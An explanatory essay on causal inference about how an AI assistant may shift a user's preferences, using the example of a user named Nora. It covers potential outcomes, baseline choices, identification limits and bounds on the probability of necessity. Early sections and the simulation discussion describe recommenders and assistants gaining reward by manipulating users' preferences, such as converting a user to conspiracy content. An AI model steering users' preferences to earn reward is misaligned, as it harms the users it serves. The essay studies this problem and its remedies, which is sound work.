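# Estimating how a person's preferences would have changed without an AI system, and why data rarely settle it

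## The question and the causal concepts it needs

People's preferences change over time, and the AI systems they use can be one of the causes. Working out how someone's preferences would have developed without a particular system is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. Suppose Nora has used an AI assistant for six months. She used to take her personal problems to a close friend, but now she prefers to take them to the assistant. The causal question is how much of that change the assistant caused.

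The assistant may not have caused all of the change, even though the change came after it. Nora's friend may have moved to another city in the second month, and Nora might then have stopped confiding in her with or without an assistant to turn to. To work out how much the assistant contributed, one would need to know what Nora would prefer today had she never used it, and nobody has observed those six months without the assistant.

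### Why designers want the answer

A system rewarded for satisfying its users can earn that reward by giving people what they already want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe this incentive in recommenders, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because they are stronger and so produce more engagement. A recommender trained on long-run engagement therefore earns more reward by moving users towards those tastes.

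*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical toy example. Bob dislikes conspiracy content and rates his first dose of it at −100. That dose turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further dose at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step scores highest by converting him. An assistant trained on Nora's satisfaction over many months could be in a similar position. If she is easier to please once she confides in it daily, training would reward it for encouraging that habit, even if nobody at the company intended this.

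One proposed remedy is to stop letting the changed user do the rating. Under an objective that Carroll and colleagues call the natural shifts reward, the preferences that the user would have had at each moment without the system determine the score for what the system does at that moment:

score = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | baseline policy) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here θ is a possible set of preferences, and R_θ is the reward that someone with those preferences would give to the transition from state s_t to state s_{t+1} under action a_t. If Nora, without the assistant, would still prefer phoning her friend in month six, then a long evening session with the assistant gets the reward she would give it with that preference. The remedy is imperfect even in theory, because preferences that arise naturally can also favour influence that a person would come to regret. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022),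 in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a related scheme that removes the reward a system gets through changes in preferences. This scheme also requires estimating how preferences would develop under some default behaviour.

Everything in the formula depends on P(θ_t = θ | baseline policy), which no log file contains. The baseline policy is the behaviour chosen to represent "without the system", and the baseline path is how Nora's preferences would develop under that policy. The designers could choose no action, random recommendations or some other behaviour, and the size of the assistant's influence depends on their choice.

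### Two outcomes for one person

Influence is a kind of causation, so it has to be defined by a comparison. Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and his notation gives each person two values of the outcome so that they can be compared. Let A = 1 if Nora uses the assistant for six months and A = 0 if the baseline policy runs instead. Let Y be her rating, at the end of the six months, of how strongly she would prefer to take a personal problem to an AI assistant rather than to her friend, on a scale from 0 to 10. She can give this rating whether or not she has used the assistant, which makes the comparison possible. Y(1) is the rating she would give after six months with the assistant, and Y(0) is the rating she would give after six months under the baseline policy. These are her potential outcomes, the values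 a variable would take for a given person under each treatment, whether or not that treatment happened. The effect of the assistant on Nora is the difference Y(1) − Y(0).

The assistant's effect on Nora's preference can differ from the total change in it. If, to use invented figures, she would have answered 2 at the outset and answers 7 now, her preference has moved by 5 points. If she would have reached 4 without the assistant, once her friend had moved away, the assistant's effect is 7 − 4 = 3 points, and the other 2 points would have happened anyway. She might even have reached 7 without the assistant, in which case it had no effect on where she ended up. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, give a similar example of a patient, Hera, who gets a new heart and is alive five days later. She would also have been alive without the transplant, so it had no effect on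 her survival.

The notation depends on assumptions. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, list two at the start: each treatment comes in only one version, and one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Both look doubtful here. The company may have replaced the model behind the assistant twice in six months, in which case "using the assistant" refers to several treatments. The friend may also have started confiding in an assistant, and may phone less for that reason. "Nora without the assistant" could then mean that the friend also goes without one or that she still has hers, and Y(0) may differ between the two cases. The definition of Y(0) therefore has to specify what the friend does.

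### A model of how the outcomes arise

Potential outcomes name the two values without any account of where they come from. A structural causal model supplies the account. In the definition that Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each variable is a function of its direct causes and of a noise term, and the noise terms have a probability distribution. For Nora a very small model might read:

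L = f_L(ε_L)

A = f_A(L, ε_A)

Y = f_Y(A, L, ε_Y)

L is 1 if the friend has moved away and 0 if not. It appears in the equation for A because people whose friends move away are more likely to start using an assistant, and in the equation for Y because they are also less inclined to confide in a friend who lives far away. The term ε_Y represents everything else that affects Nora's preference, such as her temperament, an old quarrel, or the fact that she finds some things easier to type than to say. Calling it "noise" is a little misleading because it isn't measurement error.

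As a numerical example, suppose the last equation is Y = 1 + 2L + 3A + ε_Y, where ε_Y averages zero over the population and does not depend on L or A. The friend's departure adds 2 points and the assistant adds 3. These coefficients are invented, like the scores above, and are consistent with them.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which Komanduri and colleagues describe as seeing, doing and imagining. The layers differ in what one does to the model and in what one has to know.

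Seeing concerns which things occur together. An example is how strongly people who use the assistant prefer it to their friends, written P(Y | A = 1). We can answer this with a large enough survey, without changing any equations or assuming anything about causes.

Doing concerns what would happen if someone acted, such as how strongly people would prefer the assistant if they all received it. Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(A = 1)). In the model, one replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged, so the friend's departure no longer affects who uses the assistant. The resulting interventional quantity describes a population, or a group within it such as people whose closest friend has moved away. An ideal experiment can measure it by randomly assigning people to the assistant or the baseline policy and comparing their answers.

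Imagining starts from what did happen to a particular person. Nora used the assistant, her friend moved, and she now answers 7. What she would have answered without the assistant is an individual counterfactual, and a structural causal model yields it in three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. Abduction works back from the facts to Nora's noise term: 7 = 1 + 2 + 3 + ε_Y, so ε_Y = 1. Action replaces the equation for A with A = 0. Prediction runs the altered model with her noise term: 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4. The result is about Nora because it keeps her noise term. With a fresh random value of ε_Y, it would describe someone whose friend had moved away, but not her in particular.

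The 4 can be trusted only as far as the equation that produced it. *3 layer causal hierarchy* states that randomized trials can estimate interventional expressions, but individual counterfactuals require structural equations, or at least known properties of them. The invented equation gives every person the same effect of 3 points. Real people presumably differ, so an average effect of 3 points among people in Nora's situation is compatible with an effect on Nora of 0 or 6.

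The line between doing and imagining is easy to cross without noticing. Wu and Wang offer a test for it. If a quantity depends only on how Y(1) is distributed across people and on how Y(0) is distributed, each taken separately, it belongs with interventions. If it depends on how the two values pair up within the same people, or on one individual's missing value, it is a counterfactual quantity and needs stronger assumptions. The average effect passes the test, because an average of differences is just a difference of averages. Now reduce Nora's scale to a yes or no, with Y = 1 for anyone who prefers the assistant to the friend, and consider the share of users now preferring the assistant who would not have done so without it:

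P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Statisticians call this the probability of necessary causation, and it corresponds to the "but for" test in law. Although it describes a group and sounds like an ordinary statistic, computing it requires both potential outcomes for the same people.

The quantity designers need for the scoring rule given earlier depends on when they ask. On Nora's first day, they know her age, her habits and what she has told the assistant so far. If they ask then how the preferences of such a person tend to develop under the baseline policy, they are asking about an intervention. If they ask in month six how Nora's own preferences would have developed under that policy, using what they have learned about her since, they are asking for an individual counterfactual. The question "What would this user have preferred without the system?" covers both, which may be why people who use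 it do not always say which they mean.

### Confounding

Confounding can bias an estimate of the average effect that comes from comparing people who use the assistant with people who do not. It occurs when treatment and outcome share a common cause, which makes them move together even if the treatment has no effect. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with a study of pedestrians. When one person looks up at the sky, others tend to look up too, but they all also look up when they hear a thunderous noise. Part of the association between one person's looking up and the next person's therefore comes from the noise.

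In the small model, the friend's departure corresponds to the noise. Suppose 80 per cent of the assistant's users and 20 per cent of non-users have had a close friend move away. Users then average 1 + 2(0.8) + 3 = 5.6 points and non-users average 1 + 2(0.2) = 1.4. The gap is 4.2 points, although the assistant adds only 3.

If the company knows whose friends have moved, it can compare users with non-users within each group, and the gap is 3 in both. But it is likely to know about some common causes and not others. Nora may have been growing less fond of her friend for a year before she installed anything, which could explain both the installation and much of what she now prefers. Random assignment deals with all common causes, known and unknown, because a coin toss shares no causes with her feelings about her friend.

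### Identification and estimation

A survey of ten million people would give a more precise estimate of the 4.2, but would not bring it closer to 3. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, distinguish identification, which concerns what one can learn from a given kind of data, from estimation, which concerns how to learn it from the limited amount one has. They credit the word "identifiability" to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 set apart the limits on what one can learn "even from an infinite number of observations".

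A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. To check this, one considers every possible state of the world that satisfies the assumptions and would produce the same data, and sees whether the quantity has the same value in all of them. For example, someone who knows only that a number's square is 4 cannot tell whether the number is 2 or −2, and measuring the square more precisely does not help. If they also assume the number is positive, it must be 2.

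The survey of assistant users has the same problem. Without a record of whose friends have moved, the 4.2-point gap could arise because the assistant adds 3 points and confounding adds 1.2, or because the assistant adds nothing and confounding adds all 4.2. If the company had assigned the assistant by coin toss, only one average effect would fit the data. So whether a quantity is identified depends on the kind of data and the assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in an overview also called *Causal Inference*, note that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those that suffice for describing associations. When a quantity is not identified, the data and assumptions may still limit it to a range. If we assume only the scale, Nora's Y(0) lies between 0 and 10, so the assistant's effect on her lies between −3 and 7.

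Sampling error is a different and more tractable problem. In a teaching example from Hernán and Robins, 7 of 13 transplant patients die. If the 13 are a random sample from a very large population, the best estimate of that population's death rate is 7/13, or 54 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 81 per cent. More patients would narrow the interval, but it accounts only for random sampling error. Bias from confounding does not shrink as the sample grows, so the interval overstates certainty in very large studies, such as those run by companies with millions of users.

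Identification also does not guarantee a usable estimate. *What can be estimated?* (2019) criticizes the habit of treating "identifiable" as a synonym for "estimable from data". It argues that identification results cannot show which causal questions are answerable unless researchers know more about the causal functions than they usually assume.

### Four obstacles

Nora's baseline path presents difficulties even before estimation begins. Nobody observes the path she did not take, and *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) points out that nobody can ever sample the outcomes Y(0) and Y(1) as a pair. The assistant reacts to her, so what it does on a given evening depends on the state of mind whose causes are in question. Researchers have to infer her hidden preferences from what she chooses and says. Some quantities designers would like to use also combine two histories that cannot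 both happen, such as the reward from six months of conversations with the assistant, as judged by a Nora who never had them.

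## Deciding what "without the system" means

Before estimating Nora's baseline path, researchers have to choose a baseline policy to run in place of the assistant and decide whether they want the path of an average user, of people like Nora, or of Nora herself. They can't make either choice from data.

Suppose that Nora now rates her preference for the assistant at 7, but would have answered 4 in a world without AI assistants. If only this company's product had been missing, she would have installed a competitor's and answered 6.5. Both comparisons are valid. Assistants in general raised her rating by 3 points, and this company's product accounts for half a point beyond what a competitor's would have done. If every company takes its competitors as the baseline, each can truthfully report that it changed almost nothing, even though their products together moved her by 3 points.

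### Doing nothing

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the baseline. They assume that the system has a "no-operation" action, and they write π_noop for the policy of always taking it. Let ξ^θ = (θ_0, …, θ_{H−1}) be the sequence of a person's preferences over H steps. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution of that sequence under inaction, P(ξ^θ | π_noop). A policy π influences the person's preferences if it produces a different distribution:

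P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Under this definition, a system that shifts preferences by accident still influences them. The definition also counts changes in beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person evaluates what happens, because θ includes all of these. If Nora phones less because she learned from the assistant that friends often tire of hearing about the same problem, that is influence too.

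Inaction is close to what people ordinarily mean by "without the system", and using it as the baseline doesn't require deciding which changes in preference are good. But Carroll and colleagues concede that it can be hard in practice to find an action that amounts to doing nothing, and they advise extra caution about influence where this is hardest. In one of their toy examples, a recommender can show either news or clickbait, and neither is inaction. They treat news as the default because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it, but they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". If they had treated clickbait as the default, showing news would have counted as influence instead.

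The same difficulty arises with an assistant. Suppose Nora writes to it at eleven at night about a quarrel with her sister and gets an empty reply. She has just confided in something that did not answer, so her position differs from that of someone who never installed the program. A better version of inaction is that the assistant was never on her phone. But then she would do something else with the evening. She might call her friend, read a forum, write in a diary or open another company's assistant, and these could change her preference in different ways. The baseline is incomplete until the designers specify which of these options she had.

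### Random recommendations and other feeds

For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues (2022) start from an ideal case in which a user has access to all the content, can take all of it in, and has full control over how their preferences change. No such users exist, so the researchers substitute a recommender that picks items at random and call the changes that happen under it "natural preference shifts". Random selection at least removes any strategy from the choice of items. It is also practical, because a company could run a random feed for some of its users or simulate one.

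A random feed still influences people, however. It shows topics in the same proportions as the pool of content, so if nine tenths of a platform's videos are about football, nine tenths of the feed will be too. The pool may in turn reflect what earlier recommenders encouraged people to make. Even an evenly mixed pool can change preferences. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, topics were spread evenly around a circle, and users' preferences began near 130 degrees. Those preferences drifted towards 80 degrees under random recommendations, and towards 270 under recommenders trained on engagement. In a different simulation, Farquhar and colleagues also saw preferences drift under a random policy, because their simulated users grew more interested in whatever they were shown.

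So the two baselines can give opposite results. A shift that happens under random recommendations but would not have happened under inaction is natural by the 2022 paper's standard and influence by the 2024 definition.

A random baseline barely makes sense for an assistant like Nora's, which has no pool of ready-made items to draw from. If it answered her with replies taken at random from other people's conversations, she would probably stop using it within a day, and the real baseline would be whatever she did after that.

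Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content face a similar choice. According to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers most often compare an algorithm with a reverse-chronological feed, though some use another recommender or no platform at all. A chronological feed is easy to build and explain. But it favours accounts that post often, and a user may have found many of those accounts through earlier recommendations.

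Taking away the platform removes much more than the ranking algorithm. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment from before the 2018 US election in which people lost access to Facebook. They became less polarized and reported greater well-being, but consumed less news. An experiment like this measures the effect of the whole service, including messages from friends, so it cannot by itself show how much of that effect comes from the ranking of posts.

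### Freezing or forecasting preferences

Designers can also skip the replacement system and make an assumption about the preferences themselves, most simply that they would have stayed as they were. Carroll and colleagues include initial preferences among their comparisons, though they describe the idea as very crude. This approach needs only a measurement at the start and no forecast, but designers who use it attribute to the system every change that would have happened anyway. If they assume Nora's preference would have stayed at 2, they attribute all 5 points of her change to the assistant, including the 2 that came from her friend's move. If they trained an assistant only to keep people's preferences close to where they started, they would reward it for keeping people from changing.

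Farquhar and colleagues offer three baselines and say what designers need to know for each. To remove a system's incentive to act through a delicate state, such as a user's preferences, designers need a stand-in for what those preferences would be n steps from now. In the paper's notation, z_t is the user's current preferences and s_t is the rest of the situation.

With a policy baseline, designers choose a policy π̄ that they trust and draw future preferences from p_π̄(Z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t), the distribution that this policy would produce. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, provided the designers can simulate the whole system well enough. For Nora, π̄ might be last year's version of the assistant. But the designers' trust may be misplaced. If last year's version also drew people away from their friends, the comparison shows only what the new version adds.

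With a state baseline, designers write down a rule for how preferences usually change, such as "people whose closest friend moves away gain two points in six months", instead of specifying a replacement policy. This works if they know the rule. But if they estimate it from recent data, many of the people in the data will have been using assistants, so the rule will already include the influence they want to measure.

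A fixed-state baseline holds a person's preferences constant, for example at their initial values. It suits cases where designers can record the preferences and expect them to change little. That expectation might be reasonable over an afternoon, but not over six months in which a close friend moves away.

Whichever of these stand-ins the designers use, it must not depend on what the system does. Otherwise the system could gain by shifting the baseline, and the incentive to change preferences would return.

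The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues gives some idea of how much the choice of baseline matters. They score the items a user chose by the preferences the user ended up with, then by the baseline preferences, and use the difference between the two totals as the distance from the baseline. From their published scores, the distance for a recommender trained on long-run engagement is 7.6 points from initial preferences and 8.6 from the random-feed path. For one trained only on immediate engagement, it is 3.7 points from both. The long-run recommender therefore moved users further by either baseline, but how much it moved them depends on which baseline is used. This is one simulated world, which the researchers set up so that the long-run recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and the two baselines may not rank recommenders the same way elsewhere.

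Because there is no single right baseline, Carroll and colleagues use several. They treat initial preferences and natural preference shifts as "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalize a recommender for moving users away from either. The list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method will also penalize some harmless changes. That is tolerable in a safety check, but the method is less suited to measuring how much a system changed its users, because a weighted mixture of two baselines does not describe any course a person's life could have taken.

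### A reference suited to the setting

Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. Minimal intervention may be the right baseline in some settings, but for an educational program they suggest comparison with a human tutor. A good teacher changes pupils' interests, so it would be odd to fault a mathematics program for changing those interests more than no teaching would. For Nora, the equivalent might be six months of conversations with a volunteer on a telephone helpline.

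This kind of baseline draws on people's existing sense of how much influence a teacher or counsellor may properly have. But it mixes a judgement about acceptable influence into the measurement. If a program and a tutor would each turn a pupil from music to engineering, the comparison shows no effect, even though the program changed the pupil's preference. Tutors also differ in how forceful they are, so a company could make its product look restrained by comparing it with a forceful tutor.

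Kanwal and Tran defend the variation by pointing to cases where a baseline of no intervention serves people badly. Someone whose preferences are already being shaped by an addiction may need help to change direction, and any effective help will count as influence. Such cases are a reason to separate the size of an effect from whether it is welcome, but they do not show that no intervention is the wrong baseline for measuring the size.

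There is a good case for measuring against a baseline that somebody could run. For example, a company can withhold its assistant from some people and leave everything else on their phones unchanged, or it can keep an old version in service. Others can then check claims about what happens under these baselines, but they cannot check claims about a hypothetical user who has seen all the content in the world.

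### When the baseline begins

Designers also have to decide when the baseline takes over. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between a new recommender that takes over today and one that had been in place since the user's first interaction. The first comparison suits a company deciding what to release next, but it misses any influence the old recommender has already had, because users whose preferences have moved to an extreme begin the comparison there.

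The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues also starts from the current preferences z_t at each decision, so in month six it would start from Nora's 7. If she would stay at 7 with the assistant and fall only to 6.8 after a month without it, the measured effect for that month is 0.2 points, even though the assistant has moved her by 3 since she installed it. Adding up these monthly effects will not generally give 3 points, because each month's baseline already includes the assistant's influence from earlier months. Measuring the full effect on Nora requires a baseline that starts on the day she installed the assistant.

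### From the average path to one person's path

After settling the baseline, the designers still have to decide whose path they want to estimate. The table lists four options, from least to most ambitious. Y_t(0) is a person's rating in month t under the baseline policy, Y_t(1) is the rating with the assistant, and X stands for traits recorded before the assistant arrived.

| What one wants to know | In symbols | A use that it suits |
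|---|---|---|
| The average path | E[Y_t(0)] | Comparing two versions of an assistant before release |
| The average path for people with given traits | E[Y_t(0) ∣ X = x] | Checking whether people who live alone change more than others |
| The distribution of individual effects | P(Y_t(1) − Y_t(0) > c) | Estimating how many users the assistant moved by more than c points |
| One person's path | Nora's own Y_t(0), given what happened to her | Judging a complaint that the assistant changed Nora |

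An average is enough for the limit on influence that Kanwal and Tran propose. They define the divergence between a policy π and a baseline π_0 at time t as

Δ_θ(t; π, π_0) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t])

where d is a measure of distance. They then cap both the divergence at each step and its total over time. The formula contains only two average preference states, one for each policy. If an assistant moved half of its users 3 points towards itself and the other half 3 points towards their friends, the averages would be equal and the assistant would pass, even though it had changed everyone.

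Averages for people with given traits can reveal such a split if the traits separate the two halves, for example if the assistant draws in people who live alone and sends everyone else back to their friends. The traits must predate the assistant, because it may have caused any later ones. Adding more detailed traits narrows the group to people more like Nora, but the result is still a group average, and two people with identical records can respond differently.

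By Wu and Wang's test, the first two rows of the table are interventional quantities and the last two are counterfactual. The full distribution of ratings under each policy, taken separately, is also interventional.

The penalty in the 2022 paper is harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues want to know what preferences "the user at hand" would have had under a safe policy, which sounds like one person's path. Their method infers the person's initial preferences from their record, then simulates forward from there. Applied to Nora, it would describe people who probably started with the same preferences she did. Her friend moved away in the second month, but the simulation would leave such events to chance, so the result is an average for a finely described group.

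Farquhar and colleagues' definition goes further by using an individual counterfactual, the preferences that would follow from the default action with every noise term held at its actual value. The baselines they suggest for practical use mostly replace that counterfactual with a draw from a distribution.

The 2024 definition of influence requires only two distributions, P(ξ^θ | π) and P(ξ^θ | π_noop), each describing what happens under a single policy. If researchers could observe preferences directly, a randomized experiment would be enough to compare them.

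Suppose every user in a population starts at 5 on Nora's scale. After six months with the assistant, half are at 2 and half are at 8, and the split would have been the same without it. The assistant may have affected nobody, or everyone who would have gone to 2 may have gone to 8, and everyone who would have gone to 8 may have gone to 2. By the definition, the assistant has no influence in either case because the distributions are the same, even though in the second case it moved every user by 6 points.

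The natural shifts reward, the scoring rule that uses the preferences people would have had without the system, behaves in the same way. Its only ingredient from the baseline path is P(θ_t = θ | π_noop), the distribution of preferences at one time. It therefore needs even less than the definition of influence, which also depends on how a person's preferences at different times go together. Suppose someone at 8 would give a long evening session with the assistant a reward of 10, and someone at 2 would give it −4. The score for the session is

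0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3

whether the assistant affected nobody or everybody. Designers can compute the 3 without knowing whether Nora herself would have been at 2 or at 8. If they wanted to score the session by her own baseline preference, the answer would be 10 or −4, and they would have to know which.

Whether the assistant changed Nora depends on the same missing fact, which is where she would have been without it. Suppose she is at 8 and complains that the assistant changed her. Her complaint is false if the assistant affected nobody, because she would have been at 8 anyway, and true if it switched everyone, because she would have been at 2. If the two distributions had differed, researchers could have concluded that the assistant changed somebody, but they still couldn't have said whether it changed Nora.

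## Why no data show one person's other path

Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for Nora, so nobody can observe the assistant's effect on her. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and he stresses the word "observe". People often have good reasons to believe something about the missing value, but those reasons include an assumption they cannot test.

One of his examples is a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the room light up is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier. This assumes that the light responds the same way whenever one tries the switch, and that having been off a moment ago does not change how it behaves now. If the light had been flickering on its own, the test would be unreliable.

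Both assumptions fail for Nora. Her preference on the day she installed the assistant doesn't show what she would have preferred six months later without it, because her friend moved away in between. Taking the assistant away now wouldn't show this either, because she has already used it for six months. Any trial that gives each person both treatments in turn faces the same difficulty.

Another option is to compare Nora with someone just like her. Laboratory scientists prepare two samples to be alike in every relevant respect, then treat only one. Holland points out that careful preparation makes this comparison plausible but cannot prove that it is valid. With people, the comparison is rarely even plausible. A woman of Nora's age and habits whose friend also moved away may still find talking on the phone much easier than Nora does.

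The remaining approach, which Holland calls the statistical solution, is to estimate an average over many people and give up on the individual.

### What a flawless trial leaves open

Suppose the company runs a flawless trial. Millions of people take part, a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, and everyone does as assigned. After six months, everyone truthfully reports whether they would rather take a personal problem to an AI assistant (Y = 1) or to their closest friend (Y = 0). Sixty per cent of those given the assistant prefer an AI assistant, compared with 40 per cent of those without it.

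The trial identifies an average effect of 20 percentage points, but it does not follow that the assistant changed the preferences of 20 per cent of people and left everyone else's as they were.

Each person belongs to one of four groups. Some would prefer the assistant whether or not they had used it, and some would prefer the friend either way. Others would prefer the assistant only if they had used it. The rest would prefer it only if they had not used it, perhaps because they liked the idea of confiding in a machine until they tried it, or because they took the assistant's advice to ring their friend more often.

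Let h be the share of people whom the assistant moves away. Without the assistant, the people who prefer it are this group and those who prefer it either way. Together they make up 40 per cent, so the share who prefer it either way is 0.4 − h. With the assistant, the people who prefer it are those who prefer it either way and those whom it moves towards it. Together they make up 60 per cent, so the share moved towards it is

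0.6 − (0.4 − h) = 0.2 + h

The remaining 0.4 − h prefer the friend either way. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.4, and the share moved towards the assistant lies between 20 and 60 per cent. Every value of h in that range gives the same trial results, as three examples show.

| | Nobody moved away (h = 0) | Some moved away (h = 0.3) | Everybody changed (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
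| Prefer the assistant only if they have used it | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Prefer the assistant only if they have not used it | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Prefer the assistant either way | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Prefer the friend either way | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Trial result with the assistant | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Trial result without it | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The percentages in the middle column come from a medical example by Wu and Wang, in which the outcome is survival. In the left-hand population, four people in five have the preference they would have had without the assistant. In the right-hand population, the assistant reversed everyone's preference.

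Suppose Nora was in the trial, received the assistant and prefers it. The chance that she would not have preferred it without receiving it is called the probability of necessary causation, or probability of necessity. Because a coin toss decided who got the assistant, the four groups have the same shares among users as in the whole population. The probability is therefore the share moved towards the assistant divided by the share of users who prefer it, (0.2 + h)/0.6. It is one third in the left-hand population, five sixths in the middle one and 1 in the right-hand one.

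Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the limits for any such trial. If p₁ is the share with the outcome under treatment and p₀ is the share without treatment, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

They call these limits sharp, which means that nobody can improve them without stronger assumptions.

When the treatment raises the share with the outcome, the lower limit is 1 − p₀/p₁, so it depends only on p₁/p₀, which epidemiologists call the relative risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held an exposure responsible when the relative risk exceeds 2, which puts the lower limit above one half. They call this a conservative reading of the "more probable than not" standard. The relative risk in Nora's trial is 1.5, so a court applying the rule would dismiss her complaint, even though the true probability could be five sixths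 or 1.

### When people choose for themselves

Nora installed the assistant herself rather than being assigned it in the trial, and people who do that may differ from the population as a whole. Researchers can learn something about them by combining the trial with a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to use it. Suppose half the population uses the assistant and, in the survey, 90 per cent of users and 20 per cent of non-users prefer it. Then out of every 100 people, 45 are users who prefer it and 10 are non-users who prefer it.

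The trial shows that 40 in every 100 people would have the preference if nobody had the assistant. Non-users already live without it and account for 10 of those 40, so the other 30 must be current users. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, call this kind of subtraction "a simple algebraic trick". It gives a result for the users as a group. Without the assistant, 30 of the 50 would have had the preference anyway, and 20 would not.

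At most 20 of the 45 users who now prefer the assistant can therefore owe that preference to having used it. At least 15 must, because only 30 would have preferred it anyway. The probability of necessity for someone like Nora lies between 15/45 and 20/45, or 33 and 44 per cent, a far narrower range than the trial alone gives. Other survey results would be less informative. If 80 per cent of users and 30 per cent of non-users preferred the assistant, the range would be 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. Recording people's traits before the trial can narrow the range further.

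### The causal hierarchy theorem

The gap in this example is typical. In 2022 Bareinboim and colleagues published the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the three layers of seeing, doing and imagining. Chen and Du (2025) explain in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* that, under this theorem, two structural causal models that match completely on a lower layer do not in general match on a higher one. Two models can therefore predict the same result for every survey and experiment but differ on what would have happened to a particular person.

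Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025) construct two such models in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*. They describe each person's response as a function from treatment to outcome. With two treatments and two outcomes, there are only four such functions, one for each of the four groups in the trial. The outcome can equal the treatment, be its opposite, always be 0 or always be 1.

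In one model, Y copies the treatment for half the population and reverses it for the other half. In the other model, Y is always 0 for half and always 1 for the other half. As with the users split between ratings of 2 and 8 earlier, both models give the same results, with 50 per cent at Y = 1 under either treatment, so no survey or experiment on these two variables can tell them apart. But the models differ in the probability that someone who has no assistant and prefers the friend would also prefer the friend if they had used one. In the copy-and-reverse model, this person must be a copier, so the probability is 0. In the model with constant outcomes, it is 1.

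The experiment supplies too few numbers to determine the shares of the four functions. The shares add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns, and the experiment supplies only two numbers. The gap is much larger on Nora's scale from 0 to 10. A person can have any of 11 ratings with the assistant and any of 11 without it, which makes 121 combinations. Their shares also add up to 1, which leaves 120 unknowns. A perfect trial gives the distribution of ratings in each arm, which is 20 numbers in total, and leaves 100 unknowns undetermined.

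Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that a quantum version of the process would supply the missing number in the two-outcome case. An experimenter would feed it a superposition of both treatments, then measure treatment and outcome together. One result of this measurement has probability one half under the copy-and-reverse model and one quarter under the other. Nobody can put Nora into a superposition of having and not having an assistant, but the proof helps show that ordinary experiments lack a measurement that depends on both of a person's responses at once.

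The theorem describes the general case, and there are exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that in some models the experimental results determine every counterfactual. For example, if nobody in the trial who went without the assistant had preferred it, h would have to be 0, and using the assistant would have changed the preference of every user who preferred it.

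### Assumptions that close the gap

When the data don't determine h, researchers can set it only by making an assumption about people. The most common assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the assistant moves nobody away. Under this assumption, h = 0, the assistant moved exactly 20 per cent of people, and the probability of necessity is one third.

Monotonicity assumes that the assistant never puts anyone off, which is a strong claim about millions of users. A single person who tried the assistant, disliked it and went back to a friend would violate it, although a few such people would barely change the result. The assumption also produces the lowest estimate that the trial allows, so a company that makes it gets the smallest possible figure for its responsibility in cases like Nora's.

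Researchers can partly test monotonicity. If the assistant moves nobody away, giving it to more people can only raise the share who prefer it, so when people choose for themselves, that share must lie between the trial's 40 and 60 per cent. In the survey with 45 users and 10 non-users who prefer the assistant, the share is 55 per cent, which passes the test. A result of 65 per cent would have shown that the assistant moves some people away, or that the survey and the trial drew on different populations. But passing is weak evidence of monotonicity, because the same survey and trial also fit a population in which the assistant moves 15 per cent of people away.

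When a question has more than two possible answers, monotonicity usually narrows the estimate only to a range, as *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) shows for ordered outcomes. Suppose half of people would answer 3 on Nora's scale without the assistant and half would answer 5, while with it half answer 5 and half answer 7. The assistant may have raised everyone's answer by 2 points, or it may have raised the 3s to 7 and left the 5s unchanged. Nobody's answer fell in either case, but Nora, who answers 7 with the assistant, would have answered 5 without it in the first case and 3 in the second.

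Rank preservation settles this. It is the assumption that people keep the same order with and without the treatment, so that someone at the 90th percentile of ratings with the assistant would also be at the 90th percentile without it. If F₁ and F₀ give the share of people at or below each rating with and without the assistant, and ratings vary continuously, then

Y(0) = F₀⁻¹(F₁(Y(1)))

In the example, Nora is in the top half with the assistant, so she would also have been in the top half without it and would have answered 5. Chen and Du study related conditions, under which each outcome either rises steadily with a person's noise term or corresponds to it one to one. They give further requirements under which any two models of these kinds agree on every counterfactual.

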